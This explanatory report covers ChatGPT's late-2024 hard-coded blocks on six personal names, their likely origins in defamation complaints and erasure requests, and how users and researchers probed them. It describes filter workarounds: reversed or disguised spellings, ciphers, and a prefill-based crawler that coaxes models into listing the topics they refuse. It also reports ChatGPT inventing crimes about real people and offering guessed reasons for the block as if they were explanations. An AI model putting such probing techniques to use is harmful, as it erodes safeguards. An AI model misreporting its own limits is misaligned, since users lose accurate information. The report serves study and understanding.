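# ChatGPT's hard refusals on specific personal names such as "David Mayer"

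## What users saw, and the parts of a chatbot service

In late November 2024, users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, noticed that it could not finish a reply containing the name "David Mayer". When a user typed "Who is David Mayer?", an answer began to appear, but partway through it vanished and the message "I'm unable to produce a response" replaced it. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes this sequence, and other reporters who tried the name got the same message.

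Shibu (2024) reports in *There Are Certain Words That Will Break ChatGPT. I Tried Them* that after the error, ChatGPT accepted no further prompts. The only option was to regenerate the reply, which produced the same error. Cuthbertson (2024) notes in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that users had to open a new chat to continue.

A prompt could fail even if it was not about David Mayer. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the name could appear anywhere in a prompt, including in the middle of a conversation, and a request to read "reyam divad" from right to left also failed. Users tried riddles and ciphers. One changed the name in their ChatGPT settings to David Mayer and asked the chatbot to recite the account information, but Cuthbertson writes that this failed too. 404 Media also saw a second error message, "There was an error generating a response", and neither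 message gave a reason.

"David Mayer" was one of six such names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists the other five: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood is an Australian mayor, Turley and Zittrain are American law professors, and Scorza is an Italian lawyer who works on data protection. Faber may be the CNBC journalist. There was no obvious candidate for David Mayer because so many people share the name. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain co-founded and directs, published a screenshot of the question "Who is Jonathan Zittrain?" with the error below it. The center also published his comparison of the message to Windows' "blue screen of death".

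OpenAI lifted the Mayer block on 2 or 3 December, about a week after the first public question about it. ChatGPT then told Shibu that the name is common and asked which David Mayer the user meant. The other five names still produced the error on 3 December, both in Shibu's test and in Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). A few people already knew about one of the five, "Brian Hood", which had been stopping ChatGPT since mid-2023.

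Users discovered the refusals in late November 2024, though most of the press coverage is dated December. Ars Technica traces the first public question to a Reddit post of 26 November. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, the entry on the *David Mayer* page is dated 30 November. By 1 December, The Express Tribune's *Bizarre ChatGPT bug prevents its from mentioning the word ‘David Mayer’* (2024) was summarising what Reddit users had found.

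### From the prompt to the screen

The ChatGPT service has several parts. The best known is the language model, a trained network that produces text piece by piece. The serving layer is software between the model and the user that delivers the model's text, checks it and can stop it. Ars Technica describes ChatGPT as a stack of AI models and content filters, and attributes the filters to OpenAI's wish to avoid embarrassment and legal trouble.

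When a user asks "Who is David Mayer?", the application sends the question and the earlier part of the conversation to OpenAI's servers. The model receives this text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the calculation over the longer text. A hundred-word reply takes at least a hundred of these rounds, and the answer isn't complete until the last one.

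A service could wait for that last round and send the whole reply at once. *Streaming responses*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says the company's API works this way by default. (The API, or application programming interface, lets developers send text to OpenAI's models from their own programs, without the ChatGPT application.) Long replies then take a long time to appear. Streaming instead shows the reply while the model is still producing it. In the guide's example, a one-line joke about atoms arrives in twelve pieces, each a single word or punctuation mark. ChatGPT streams its replies, which is why users saw an answer begin before it disappeared.

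A check can sit at several points on this route. It can scan the prompt before the model starts, the reply once it is complete, or, with streaming, the reply as it is generated. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for a service that sells access to OpenAI's models, describes a system that runs both the prompt and the reply through a set of classification models. An output filter is any check on the model's text before or while it reaches the user.

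Streaming makes it harder to filter output by meaning. OpenAI warns developers that partial text may be more difficult to evaluate, and the moderation scores it offers them arrive only after the full reply is ready, when a streamed reply is already on the screen. Filtering for a name is much easier, because the filter can simply compare the text with a list after every token.

It cannot act until the full name appears, though. "David Mayer" normally takes at least two tokens because, as one commenter pointed out in the LessWrong forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, most systems split such names at the space. "David" alone doesn't trigger a match, and by the time the model produces "Mayer", the earlier text has probably reached the reader. The service can then only remove that text, which fits what users saw.

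Outside tests suggest that the filter sat in the serving layer, not in the model. In the clearest of these tests, the names caused no trouble through the API. Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, wrote that the problem affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps.

### Refusals, classifiers and fixed rules

Most of ChatGPT's refusals look nothing like the David Mayer error. Someone who asks for instructions to build a weapon will usually get a few polite sentences that decline, perhaps with a reason and an offer of something safer. This is a trained refusal, which the model itself produces because it was trained to decline such requests. It appears on the screen word by word like any other reply. OpenAI's streaming interface has a separate message type for pieces of refusal text. The wording tends to vary between attempts, a rephrased request may get through, and the user can continue the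 conversation.

A moderation classifier is a second model that scores text and writes nothing for the user. The classifier OpenAI offers to developers returns an overall flag and thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. A higher score means more confidence that the text or image belongs in that category. OpenAI's *Moderation* gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and about 0.001 for harassment. The classifier flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence.

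The moderation classifier makes mistakes, and it is less reliable for some kinds of harmful text than for others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results for the version that the company released two months before the David Mayer episode. It uses a measure that reaches 1 when a classifier ranks every harmful text above every harmless one. On text, this version reached 0.95 for sexual content but only 0.64 for threatening harassment.

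What the user sees depends on how the application uses the scores. It might show a warning, withhold the reply or do nothing. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as an automatic decision to block. NDTV reported that one user who asked about Mayer's connection with ChatGPT without writing the name received a warning that the prompt was "illegal", which may have been a warning of this kind. Unlike that warning, the David Mayer error contained no judgement of the user's request.

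The thirteen categories are also a poor fit. They cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, several with subdivisions. None covers privacy or false statements about a person. The statement that David Mayer taught theatre history should score close to zero in every category. ChatGPT may not use the same classifier that OpenAI gives to developers, but a system that evaluates content would still be an odd explanation, because the error occurred as reliably when a name was mentioned harmlessly as when it appeared in an accusation.

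A hard-coded block is a much cruder, fixed rule that stops a reply when a listed string of characters appears, whatever the context. The set of listed strings is called the block list. The Wall Street Journal compared the rule to the IF–THEN instructions of an earlier era of computing. IFLScience's *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name David Mayer* reported that ChatGPT would repeat "David Meyer" and other variant spellings on request, while "David Mayer" gave the error in several attempts. ChatGPT also answered questions about "David de Rothschild", The Wall Street Journal noted, although many users suspected that the full name of this member of the banking family, David Mayer de Rothschild, was the reason for the block.

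To the user, a hard-coded block looks like a malfunction. The same message appears every time, with no reason or alternative, and in ChatGPT's case the chat could not continue. The typical mistake is a false positive, in which the block stops a reply that concerns someone else or contains nothing harmful. Better training might reduce a classifier's mistakes, but better training of the language model would not fix a rule that only compares letters, because such a rule cannot distinguish one David Mayer from another.

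Users could not find out about the rule by asking the chatbot either. Those who asked why it would not write the name got a reply that there were no restrictions on specific names, outside certain privacy and copyright cases, as Cuthbertson reported. After OpenAI lifted the Mayer block, a similar question produced a different answer, which listed "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" and a possible filtering issue, as quoted in Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (2024). If the block list was in the serving layer, the model probably had no information about it, and both answers were guesses presented as explanations.

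### False statements about real people

A fluent false statement by a language model is called a hallucination or, less commonly, a confabulation. The model produces likely continuations of a text, and when its training data contained little about a person, a likely continuation can include an invented job, quotation or crime. These inventions can be detailed. According to Turley, whom 404 Media quotes, ChatGPT produced a claim of sexual harassment against him, set it on a trip that never took place, placed him on a faculty where he had never taught, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

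Defamation is, roughly, a false statement of fact made to other people that damages someone's reputation. The rules differ from country to country. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and Turley wrote that ChatGPT had defamed him but did not go to court.

The right to erasure, also known as the right to be forgotten, lets people have their personal data deleted in certain cases. It comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The data need not be false, so a person might use this right even if they have no complaint about confabulation. The Wall Street Journal describes it as a way to ask search engines and chatbots to remove one's name.

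A search engine can meet such a request by dropping a link from its results. A language model has no such entry to remove because, as Techdirt points out, it is not a database with stored information on each person. Training on text about someone adjusts the same numbers that the model uses to write everything else. A block on the name stops the sentence on its way to the reader but leaves those numbers unchanged.

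## 2023 to November 2024: false accusations, deletion requests and the first blocked name

The first name reported to stop ChatGPT was "Brian Hood". In 2005 Hood was in charge of the finances at Note Printing Australia, a company owned by the country's central bank, and found out that it was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and the court case that followed took nearly a decade. The Supreme Court of Victoria commended his courage (Wilding, 2024, *Test case tanks*).

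Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, a district northwest of Melbourne, in November 2022. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), members of the public told him that ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party in the scandal. Hood later told The Courier, a regional newspaper in Victoria, that according to ChatGPT he had faced criminal charges, been found guilty and spent 30 months in jail.

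The false claim appeared in a mostly accurate account. Hood said some of the five or six paragraphs were correct in every detail, including names, dates and places. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT is 'so wildly incorrect' that an Australian whistleblower is suing it* points to Hood's real connection to the bribery case as a likely cause. A model trained on reports that mention him alongside bribes and guilty pleas can easily attribute them to him.

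Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a "concerns notice", the formal first step towards a defamation claim in Australia, and gave the company 28 days to correct the false statements. Fortune (2023) reported that James Naughton, a partner at the firm representing Hood, argued that an elected official depends on his reputation. Hood told The Courier that it was hard even to find out which company to send the letter to.

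By Hood's account, OpenAI first ignored the letter, then replied aggressively after several reminders, accepting no responsibility and relying on a small disclaimer on its website about ChatGPT's accuracy. The Courier reports that the newer version of ChatGPT began describing Hood's role correctly, while the older version returned an error message when someone asked about his past.

The newspaper attributes both changes to OpenAI's handling of the complaint. That is doubtful for the newer version's answers, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, before the threat became public, and a better model might have got Hood's story right anyway. A general improvement is a less likely explanation for the error message.

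### Whether Hood sued

He didn't. Gizmodo Australia quotes what he told The Sydney Morning Herald in February 2024: "I did not launch court action."

Much of the coverage wrongly suggests that Brian Hood sued OpenAI. In April 2023, PC Gamer reported in a headline that he was suing, while Reuters reported only that he might. The Courier wrote that he had dropped a lawsuit. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, wrote that OpenAI had "quietly settled a landmark defamation lawsuit". Browning (2026), in the law review article *Libel by Chatbot?*, still lists "Brian Hood v. OpenAI" among real-world cases, although no such case was filed.

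The word "settled" is better supported than "lawsuit", since parties can settle a claim before anyone files it. Hood's lawyer confirmed to Panichi that OpenAI had agreed to remove the incorrect content. Ars Technica also describes an agreement and dates it to April 2023, within the 28 days. This is hard to reconcile with Hood's account of an ignored letter, several reminders and a hostile reply, although a company can remove a statement without admitting fault. None of these accounts gives terms or mentions a payment. The safest description is that Hood threatened to sue, OpenAI changed what ChatGPT produced about him, and he dropped the claim.

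Cost was a large part of Hood's decision, as a Supreme Court case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, which he said he could not afford. Wilding adds that it is difficult to pursue an American company from Australia, and that chatbots make it harder to assess damages. Defamation damages depend partly on how many people the false statement reached, which is harder to establish for ChatGPT than for a newspaper with a circulation figure, because ChatGPT produces its text for one user at a time. Hood conceded to the Herald that the extent of publication would have been "arguable".

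The changes to ChatGPT weakened the claim further because they limited the harm to Hood's reputation, and so the damages he could expect. He had also been telling his side of the story in the press, and Wilding thinks the attention repaired some of that harm. Hood still had a clear complaint, but little financial reason to take it to court.

### Jonathan Turley and the invented article

Jonathan Turley's complaint became public in the same week as Hood's. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal and named a real law prof* (2023) reports that a lawyer in California had asked ChatGPT, for a research study, which legal scholars had committed sexual harassment. The answer included Turley, who found out by email.

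According to ChatGPT's text, Turley had made suggestive comments to a student and tried to touch her on a class trip to Alaska. The text cited a Washington Post article from March 2018 and said he taught at Georgetown, but he teaches at George Washington University. Turley (2023) wrote in *Defamed by ChatGPT* that it also quoted a statement from the non-existent article. When The Washington Post investigated, it found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the accusation, which a block inside ChatGPT would not have prevented.

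Hood's lawyers had set a deadline, but there is no record of Turley demanding anything specific from OpenAI. He complained publicly in a USA Today column and then on his blog on 6 April. He also saw no obvious way to get a remedy. NTD's *Professor Alleges ChatGPT Defamed Him With Fake Sexual Assault Allegations* quotes him as writing that a false story is often hard to trace by the time a person learns of it, with no clear author to pursue. He did not sue, and TechSpot wrote that he had never threatened to.

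OpenAI's only known response in 2023 was a general statement to The Washington Post, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Washington Post on ChatGPT Making Up Defamatory Accusations*. The company said it tried to be transparent with new users that ChatGPT might give inaccurate answers, and that it was making progress on accuracy. It did not mention a correction for Turley or a block on his name.

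At some point OpenAI blocked the name anyway. Turley told 404 Media that nobody from the company had contacted him, and he complained to The New York Times about its "lack of response and transparency" (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), he calls the result "cyber-erasure". The date of the block is unknown, and the press coverage doesn't mention anyone encountering it before the David Mayer episode. It could have followed his earlier column by days or by a year.

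### Guido Scorza and the Italian authority

Guido Scorza's case concerns data protection. He sat on the board of the Garante per la Protezione dei Dati Personali, the Italian data protection authority, which took ChatGPT offline in Italy for several weeks in 2023.

In a data breach on 20 March, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023). On 30 March the authority ordered a temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of personal data. According to a summary of the decision by the lawyers Liguori and Foco, the authority found, among other things, that OpenAI was failing to give people an information notice, which the GDPR requires to explain how a company uses their data.

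On 12 April the authority set conditions for lifting the order, with a deadline of 30 April for most of them. According to the Garante's press release, *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had to provide tools that let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, have inaccurate personal data generated by the service corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI also had to give non-users an easy way to object to the use of their data for its algorithms.

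According to the Italian data protection authority's list of changes, which Security Affairs quotes, OpenAI introduced a way for people to have inaccurate information erased, but said that correcting it was technically impossible for the time being. ChatGPT returned to Italy and the authority welcomed the changes, but Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that the matter was not over.

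The conditions did not specify how OpenAI should erase something from a language model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's removal request form warns that a request "does not guarantee that information about you will be removed from ChatGPT outputs". OpenAI also said that it would weigh each request against public interests such as access to information. The form's wording hints that OpenAI's approach is to remove information from the outputs. Blocking a name is a crude way to do that, since it removes accurate statements along with false ones.

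Scorza's own request is the least documented of the three. Techdirt reports that in 2023 he posted on X about how to use the right to be forgotten to delete all the data ChatGPT had on him, and infers that he made a request and that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. But the post doesn't prove that he sent a request, and nobody has published a reply from OpenAI. It is also unclear when the block began and whether he was acting for himself or demonstrating the procedure to others.

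### When the block on "Brian Hood" began

Ars Technica inferred from the date it gives for the agreement with Hood that the first name filter "possibly" appeared in April 2023. Benj Edwards, who wrote the article, was more definite in a comment on Techdirt, which had accused him of claiming to know why the names were blocked when he was speculating like everyone else. Edwards replied that the filter originated in April 2023 after the settlement with Hood, and that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed them.

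OpenAI's silence is weak evidence, because the company told The New York Times that it does not comment on individual cases. The settlement date is not much stronger, because Hood said the company ignored his first letter. Even so, some later accounts left out this uncertainty. TechSpot, for example, states as fact that OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements and added a hard-coded filter on Hood's name.

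The early sightings are a better guide to the date:

- In April 2023 Above the Law (2023), a legal news site, reported that Ars Technica had tried to reproduce the false claim about Hood and had received correct answers. A blocked name would have produced an error. The report does not say which version of ChatGPT Ars Technica used, however, and The Courier mentions the error only for the older one.
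- A Techdirt reader then commented several times that ChatGPT broke on "Brian Hood". Techdirt places these comments about a month after the legal threat, which would be early May if the month runs from the first press reports. It also places them a year and a half before its own article of December 2024, which would be closer to June.
- Ars Technica ran into the error itself in mid-2023, while writing about Hood's claim.

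The block therefore probably began between early April and June 2023. April fits, but so does May.

An April start would also coincide with the Italian deadline. Hood, an Australian complaining of defamation, had no obvious connection with the authority's conditions, but OpenAI was working on both problems in the same weeks. It may have built the filter for Hood and later used it for deletion requests, or the reverse. OpenAI has not published anything that shows which came first.

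### Why it took 19 months to become news

If the filter dates from April 2023, it had been running for about 19 months when users discovered "David Mayer". Several people had already noticed it. The Courier mentioned the error about Hood in its report on the end of his claim. That report apparently dates from February 2024, when other outlets carried the same news. Jonathan Zittrain told The New York Times that he had noticed the problem with his name "a while ago", but gave no date. He had not asked OpenAI to exclude him and did not know why it happened.

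The block was easy to miss because it took effect only when the full name came up. Few people outside Australia had reason to ask about the mayor of Hepburn Shire, and someone who asked about the bribery scandal without naming him might never have triggered the error. A law professor's name comes up more often, but mostly among colleagues, students and journalists. The subject of such a block is the person most likely to discover it, since people look up their own names.

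Those who did trigger it saw what looked like a technical fault. An overloaded server might also produce the message "There was an error generating a response", so users had little reason to suspect that the name was the cause. To find out, they would have had to try the same question with other names and notice that only one failed. Even Zittrain, who studies internet governance, attributed it to the general unpredictability of these systems, telling The New York Times that their basic architecture is "still kind of a Forrest Gump box of chocolates".

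OpenAI had not published a list of blocked names, and it had given no explanation to at least Turley and Zittrain. Outsiders could find a blocked name only by typing it. The block on Hood's name also did little to suggest that there were others, because anyone who recognised his name could reasonably assume the error was a one-off fix prompted by his legal threat.

The few people who knew about the block did little to publicize it. It came up in 2023 in the comments under other Techdirt articles, and the site planned to write about it at the time but never did.

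## 26 November to 3 December 2024: how users found "David Mayer" and compiled the list

OpenAI explained the block on "David Mayer" about a week after a Reddit user asked about it, whereas the block on "Brian Hood" had stayed obscure for well over a year. This was partly because people tested "David Mayer" in public. According to heise online's *ChatGPT's Voldemort*, many people repeated the first Reddit user's test and got the same result, so a chance fault was unlikely.

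The main dates are:

- Tuesday 26 November: a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT would not write the name. This is Ars Technica's date. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a report in The Economic Times, puts the first posts three days earlier, on OpenAI's developer forum.
- Saturday 30 November and Sunday 1 December: the question spread to X, Bluesky and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. On Bluesky, Andy Baio replied to a post by Mark Sample with an experiment of his own, which Techdirt then picked up. On the Sunday, Zoeller (2024), in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name*, offered an early analysis. He saw no "juicy conspiracy" and thought OpenAI had cut corners on regulatory compliance.
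- Monday 2 December: 404 Media reported its own tests of Zittrain's and Turley's names. By that evening, SiliconANGLE (2024) had all six names. Techdirt, still writing its article that day, found that "David Mayer" no longer caused the error.
- Tuesday 3 December: OpenAI gave its first explanation.

The Jerusalem Post got the 23 November date second-hand, and other accounts begin with Reddit. The date is still plausible, because a developer forum is a natural place to report an apparent bug, and a report there could easily go unnoticed for days. Either way, the name drew little attention before the weekend.

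Accounts of when the block ended differ by some hours. SiliconANGLE's article, last updated at 18:52 US Eastern time on Monday, still described the error in the present tense. So did Cuthbertson's article, published at 02:51 GMT on Tuesday (21:51 Eastern time on Monday). These articles and Techdirt's observation could all be right if OpenAI lifted the block late on Monday, US time. Reporters may also have run their tests hours before publication, and a change to a large online service can reach some users before others.

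OpenAI's explanation came after the name had started working again. According to ZME Science, the company told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake and that it was "working on a fix". ZME Science says the fix arrived less than a day after that statement, which fits Techdirt's observation only if OpenAI wrote the statement on Monday and The Guardian published it on Tuesday. Alternatively, OpenAI may have unblocked this one name quickly while still repairing the tool that had flagged it, or the press office may not have known the block was gone. Mind Matters' *Why does OpenAI's ChatGPT crash at the name "David Mayer"?* quotes a TechCrunch report in which OpenAI, also on Tuesday, attributed the problem to internal privacy tools.

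### Who found the other names

It is unclear who found the other five names, though a few people already knew about "Brian Hood". MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's ChatGPT patches issue that mistakenly censors "David Mayer" name* credits a Reddit user. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Crashes If You Mention the Name "David Mayer"* credits Justine Moore, an AI investor who posted about them on social media. In the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, the original poster attributed one theory about the names to a post on X that cited Reddit, so the list may also have spread from Reddit to X.

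Reports also differ on the number of names. Tangermann writes that Moore found at least six more, and ZME Science also mentions at least six others but lists only five. No sixth additional name appears in the coverage, so the figure of six is probably a miscount that included Mayer.

A Reddit post suggested a likely reason for blocking each of the six names, and Techdirt called the post "fairly comprehensive". The poster did not think a single law explained all six. As quoted in the forum thread, the post described the block as a "last resort fallback for preventing misinformation" when OpenAI faced a significant threat of legal action.

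This theory fits Hood well, since he had threatened to sue. It also fits Scorza if OpenAI treated a request for deletion as a legal threat. It fits Zittrain less well, because he had made no complaint. There was no agreed explanation for Faber's name, and Techdirt's only suggestion was another deletion request.

### Testing a guess with another name

Most of the tests that reporters and users described followed one method. Someone guessed why ChatGPT blocked a name, then asked it about other people to whom the same reason applied. An error supported the guess, while a normal answer counted against it, or at least against the stronger claim that OpenAI blocks everyone to whom the reason applies.

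An error was often weaker evidence than it looked, because the same name could fit several guesses about the cause. Turley had complained about a false accusation, but he was also a law professor, a television commentator and an author whose work appeared in a lawsuit against OpenAI, so an error on his name fit explanations based on any of these facts. The names that didn't trigger an error were more useful, though they got less attention.

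404 Media tested whether OpenAI was blocking the names of people whose work is cited in the New York Times's copyright complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. The complaint cites work by both Turley and Zittrain. 404 Media tried various other New York Times writers whose work the complaint cites, and ChatGPT returned no errors.

That rules out a block on every cited author. The shared citation was also weak evidence, because the complaint cites thousands of articles by thousands of authors, and two law professors who write often for the public could easily be among them by chance.

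Suing OpenAI for defamation was neither necessary nor sufficient for a name to be blocked. Ars Technica found that ChatGPT would write the name of Mark Walters, an American radio host who had sued the company in 2023 over an invented accusation of embezzlement. Hood's name was blocked though he had only threatened to sue, and Turley's was blocked though he had neither sued nor threatened to.

One possible reason is that OpenAI used the block to settle complaints before they reached court, and had less reason to make that concession in a case it was contesting. This would fit Hood and Walters, but it fits Turley less well, because he said nobody from the company had contacted him.

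The right-to-erasure explanation was harder to test in this way. Users would have needed to know who else had asked OpenAI to delete their data, and such requests are normally private. Tangermann writes that several of the people on Moore's list had filed requests, but the coverage points to a public trace of a request only for Scorza. ZME Science objects that plenty of other people had presumably filed requests without their names being blocked, but nobody could check this without a list of those people.

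Cuthbertson found no sign of a restriction on "David Mayer" in any major search engine or in ChatGPT's main competitors. This is evidence against a general legal ban on the name, such as a court order that applied to every company, but not against a request sent to OpenAI alone. ZME Science tried "Brian Hood" in Midjourney and got pictures, but this reveals little because an image generator doesn't write biographies that could contain errors.

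Forum users tested two more explanations. One involved Akhmed Chatayev, a Chechen member of Islamic State who had used "David Mayer" as an alias. If OpenAI wanted to suppress information about him, his real name would be the obvious one to block. But when one user asked about Chatayev, ChatGPT used his real name repeatedly, and the error appeared only when the user asked about his aliases.

A block on the string "David Mayer" would produce that result whatever the reason for the block. The test makes Chatayev himself an unlikely target, but it doesn't exclude an indirect connection, because the alias had also caused trouble for a theatre historian called David Mayer, who was confused with Chatayev on terrorist watch lists.

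The other explanation, suggested by one forum user, was that "David Mayer" might be a new example of a "glitch token", a token that appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn to use it properly. Such tokens make some language models behave strangely. Another user replied that the name is normally not a single token, that glitch tokens had not caused this error message before, and that a name so common on the internet was unlikely to be rare in the training data.

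### The Rothschild theory

The best-known explanation was that "David Mayer" meant David Mayer de Rothschild, a British environmentalist, explorer and heir to the Rothschild banking fortune. heise online notes that he came up first in a Google search for "David Mayer", so users who looked up the name could easily arrive at this theory.

Some users then suspected that a rich and powerful man had arranged for ChatGPT not to name him. Cuthbertson quotes one user who concluded that ChatGPT would protect "those with the ways and means" to make it do so. 404 Media counted five threads about the name on the Reddit forum r/conspiracy, where many participants favoured de Rothschild as the explanation.

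The theory also drew on a much older one about the Rothschilds, a Jewish family who became prominent bankers in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Antisemites have long claimed that the family secretly controls governments, banks and the press, and someone who already believed this could easily take an unexplained error at a Rothschild's name as proof of censorship. Other users who suspected de Rothschild were not antisemitic and simply thought he might have filed a deletion request, which would have been an ordinary use of European law.

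Some news coverage made the rumoured identification look firmer than it was. SiliconANGLE gave David Mayer's "full name" as David Mayer de Rothschild. The Jerusalem Post called de Rothschild the only somewhat notable person named David Mayer, although it then mentioned a musician of that name and left out the historian. OpenAI had not yet commented.

ZME Science and The Wall Street Journal both found that ChatGPT would talk about "David de Rothschild". This suggested that the block wasn't meant to hide him, because a well-designed block would also have stopped questions under such an obvious version of his name.

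The form of the blocked name is another reason for doubt. If the list had contained "David Mayer de Rothschild", a rule that compares strings would not have blocked "David Mayer" alone. The entry must have been the shorter name, or something equivalent, which many other people share.

Even so, a user could easily run a test that seemed to confirm the theory. The Jerusalem Post disguised the name as "D@vid M@yer de Rothschild" and asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT listed online sources about him and then returned the error. Given a similarly disguised name without "de Rothschild", ChatGPT gave an answer that did not mention him.

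ChatGPT probably identified de Rothschild from the surname and then began to write his full name, which contains "David Mayer". A believer might conclude that ChatGPT was protecting him in particular, but that is less likely. The Chatayev test had gone wrong in the same way. In both cases the error came from the two blocked words and did not show why OpenAI had blocked them.

De Rothschild told The Guardian, as ZME Science quotes him, that he had not asked for his name to be removed and had never had any contact with ChatGPT. He blamed conspiracy theories for the story. No evidence of a request from him has emerged, and the test with "David de Rothschild" supports his account, though his denial can't rule out that someone acted on his behalf.

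### Names that nobody would guess

Users can guess only the names that fit a theory they already have. A user who suspects defamation will try people who have complained about defamation, and one who suspects copyright will try authors. Neither is likely to try a private person in Lyon who sent OpenAI a deletion form. If the list contained such people, users searching in late November would almost certainly have missed them.

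This also makes it risky to draw conclusions from what the six names have in common. ZME Science observed that the five besides Mayer belonged to people who worked with the law or privacy, or who had some dealings with ChatGPT. That pattern may reflect OpenAI's list, but it may equally reflect which names users thought to try. Faber is a partial exception, because no theory clearly led users to his name, and it is unknown how someone came to test it.

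On his website, DevelopSense, the software tester Michael Bolton proposed combining the thousand most common first names with the thousand most common surnames to see whether other pairs caused the same problem. This search would need no theory of why names failed. Bolton did not work out what this would take, so the arithmetic that follows is this report's own.

A thousand first names and a thousand surnames make a million pairs. A tester could paste 100 pairs into each prompt and ask ChatGPT to repeat them, which would take 10,000 replies to cover every pair. If ChatGPT stops partway through a reply, at least one of the 100 pairs in that prompt is blocked; otherwise, none are.

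The tester can find a single blocked pair by repeatedly halving the batch and keeping the half that fails. This takes at most seven further replies, because seven halvings are enough for up to 128 pairs. Watching where the reply stops may be quicker. In one of Bolton's own trials, it broke off after "David", where the surname should have appeared. The tester then needs one more reply to check the rest of the batch without the blocked pair, so even 20 blocked names would add only about 160 replies to the original 10,000.

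At ten seconds per reply, the whole search would take about 28 hours, which is a lot of work for one person typing by hand but not for a program. But the tester would have to automate the ChatGPT application itself because, as Willison noted, the names caused no errors through the API. Limits on how many messages each account can send would slow the search further.

The larger problem is that the search could miss two names that Reddit users already had. A thousand common surnames would probably not include Zittrain or Scorza, which are both rare in the United States, and Guido is not a common American first name either. Extending the list to 10,000 surnames would raise the number of replies needed to 100,000 and might still miss them.

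Testing the names of real people would be more efficient. With the same 10,000 replies, a tester could check a million names from encyclopedias, staff directories and newspaper bylines. Such a list would very likely include Zittrain and Turley, and perhaps Scorza. It would still miss most private individuals, who may well be the majority of people who ask for their data to be deleted.

A much smaller test could limit the possible length of the block list. If a tester drew 10,000 names at random from that million, checking them would take 100 replies. Suppose all of them passed. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, an event that does not occur in *n* independent trials probably has a true rate below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which here would mean fewer than about 300 blocked names in the full million. The test would probably not find any new names, but it could show whether OpenAI was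 blocking a handful of people or many thousands. There is no sign that anyone tried it that week.

### Automated searches for refused topics

Researchers have since automated a related search. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal discovery, the task of finding every topic that a model refuses to discuss, without knowing in advance what to look for. Its method, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, uses the model's own text to suggest what to test next.

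The crawler relies on prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. It starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and a prefilled opening in which the model claims to remember the full list of forbidden topics, followed by the number one. A model that would normally decline the question tends to continue the list. The crawler takes up to ten terms from each answer and removes duplicates.

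The crawler then checks whether the model really refuses these terms, because the model could have made up the list. For each new term, the crawler has the model write six requests about it, then sends them back without the prefilled answer. If the model refuses at least half the time, either to write the requests or to answer them, the term counts as refused and becomes a starting point for another round.

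The check needed this extra step because an earlier version missed cases in which the model refused because of the kind of request, such as an incomplete question or one about its personal preferences. In that version, the researchers put each term into a simple question, such as what the model thought of it. This caught refusals on subjects such as fraud.

To measure how much the crawler finds, Rager and colleagues tested it on Tulu-3-8B, a small open model whose public safety training data covers 36 topics the model should refuse. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of these topics according to the paper's detailed results, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics revealed 28 and took fewer prompts.

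The crawler's advantage was clearer on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It found refusals that direct questions had not revealed, on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan and protests. The researchers had no complete list of the topics this model refuses, so they could not calculate what share the crawler had found.

Like the Reddit users who searched by hand, the crawler uses each discovery to decide where to look next. It works because refused topics tend to be related in meaning, but blocked names need not be. A mayor in Victoria and a data protection official in Rome may have nothing in common except a complaint to OpenAI, and a model cannot learn about a private complaint from its training data.

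Another practical obstacle is that OpenAI's API did not support prefilling, as Rager and colleagues point out. Their method also cannot identify where a refusal comes from, and its results depend on which version of a service they test. They examined a model that Perplexity, an AI search company, had retrained to remove DeepSeek's political censorship. The full version refused none of ten groups of political topics, while a compressed version refused all ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service was running the compressed version, a problem the company had fixed by 8 April 2025.

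ChatGPT's name block is a more extreme case of the same difficulty, because a crawler using the API would have found none of the six names.

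## How outside tests placed the filter after the model

On 30 November 2024, an X user named Marcel Samyn got an OpenAI large language model (LLM) to write "David Mayer" through the API. NDTV quotes his conclusion that the problem was "not on the LLM level" and came from a verification layer that ChatGPT adds.

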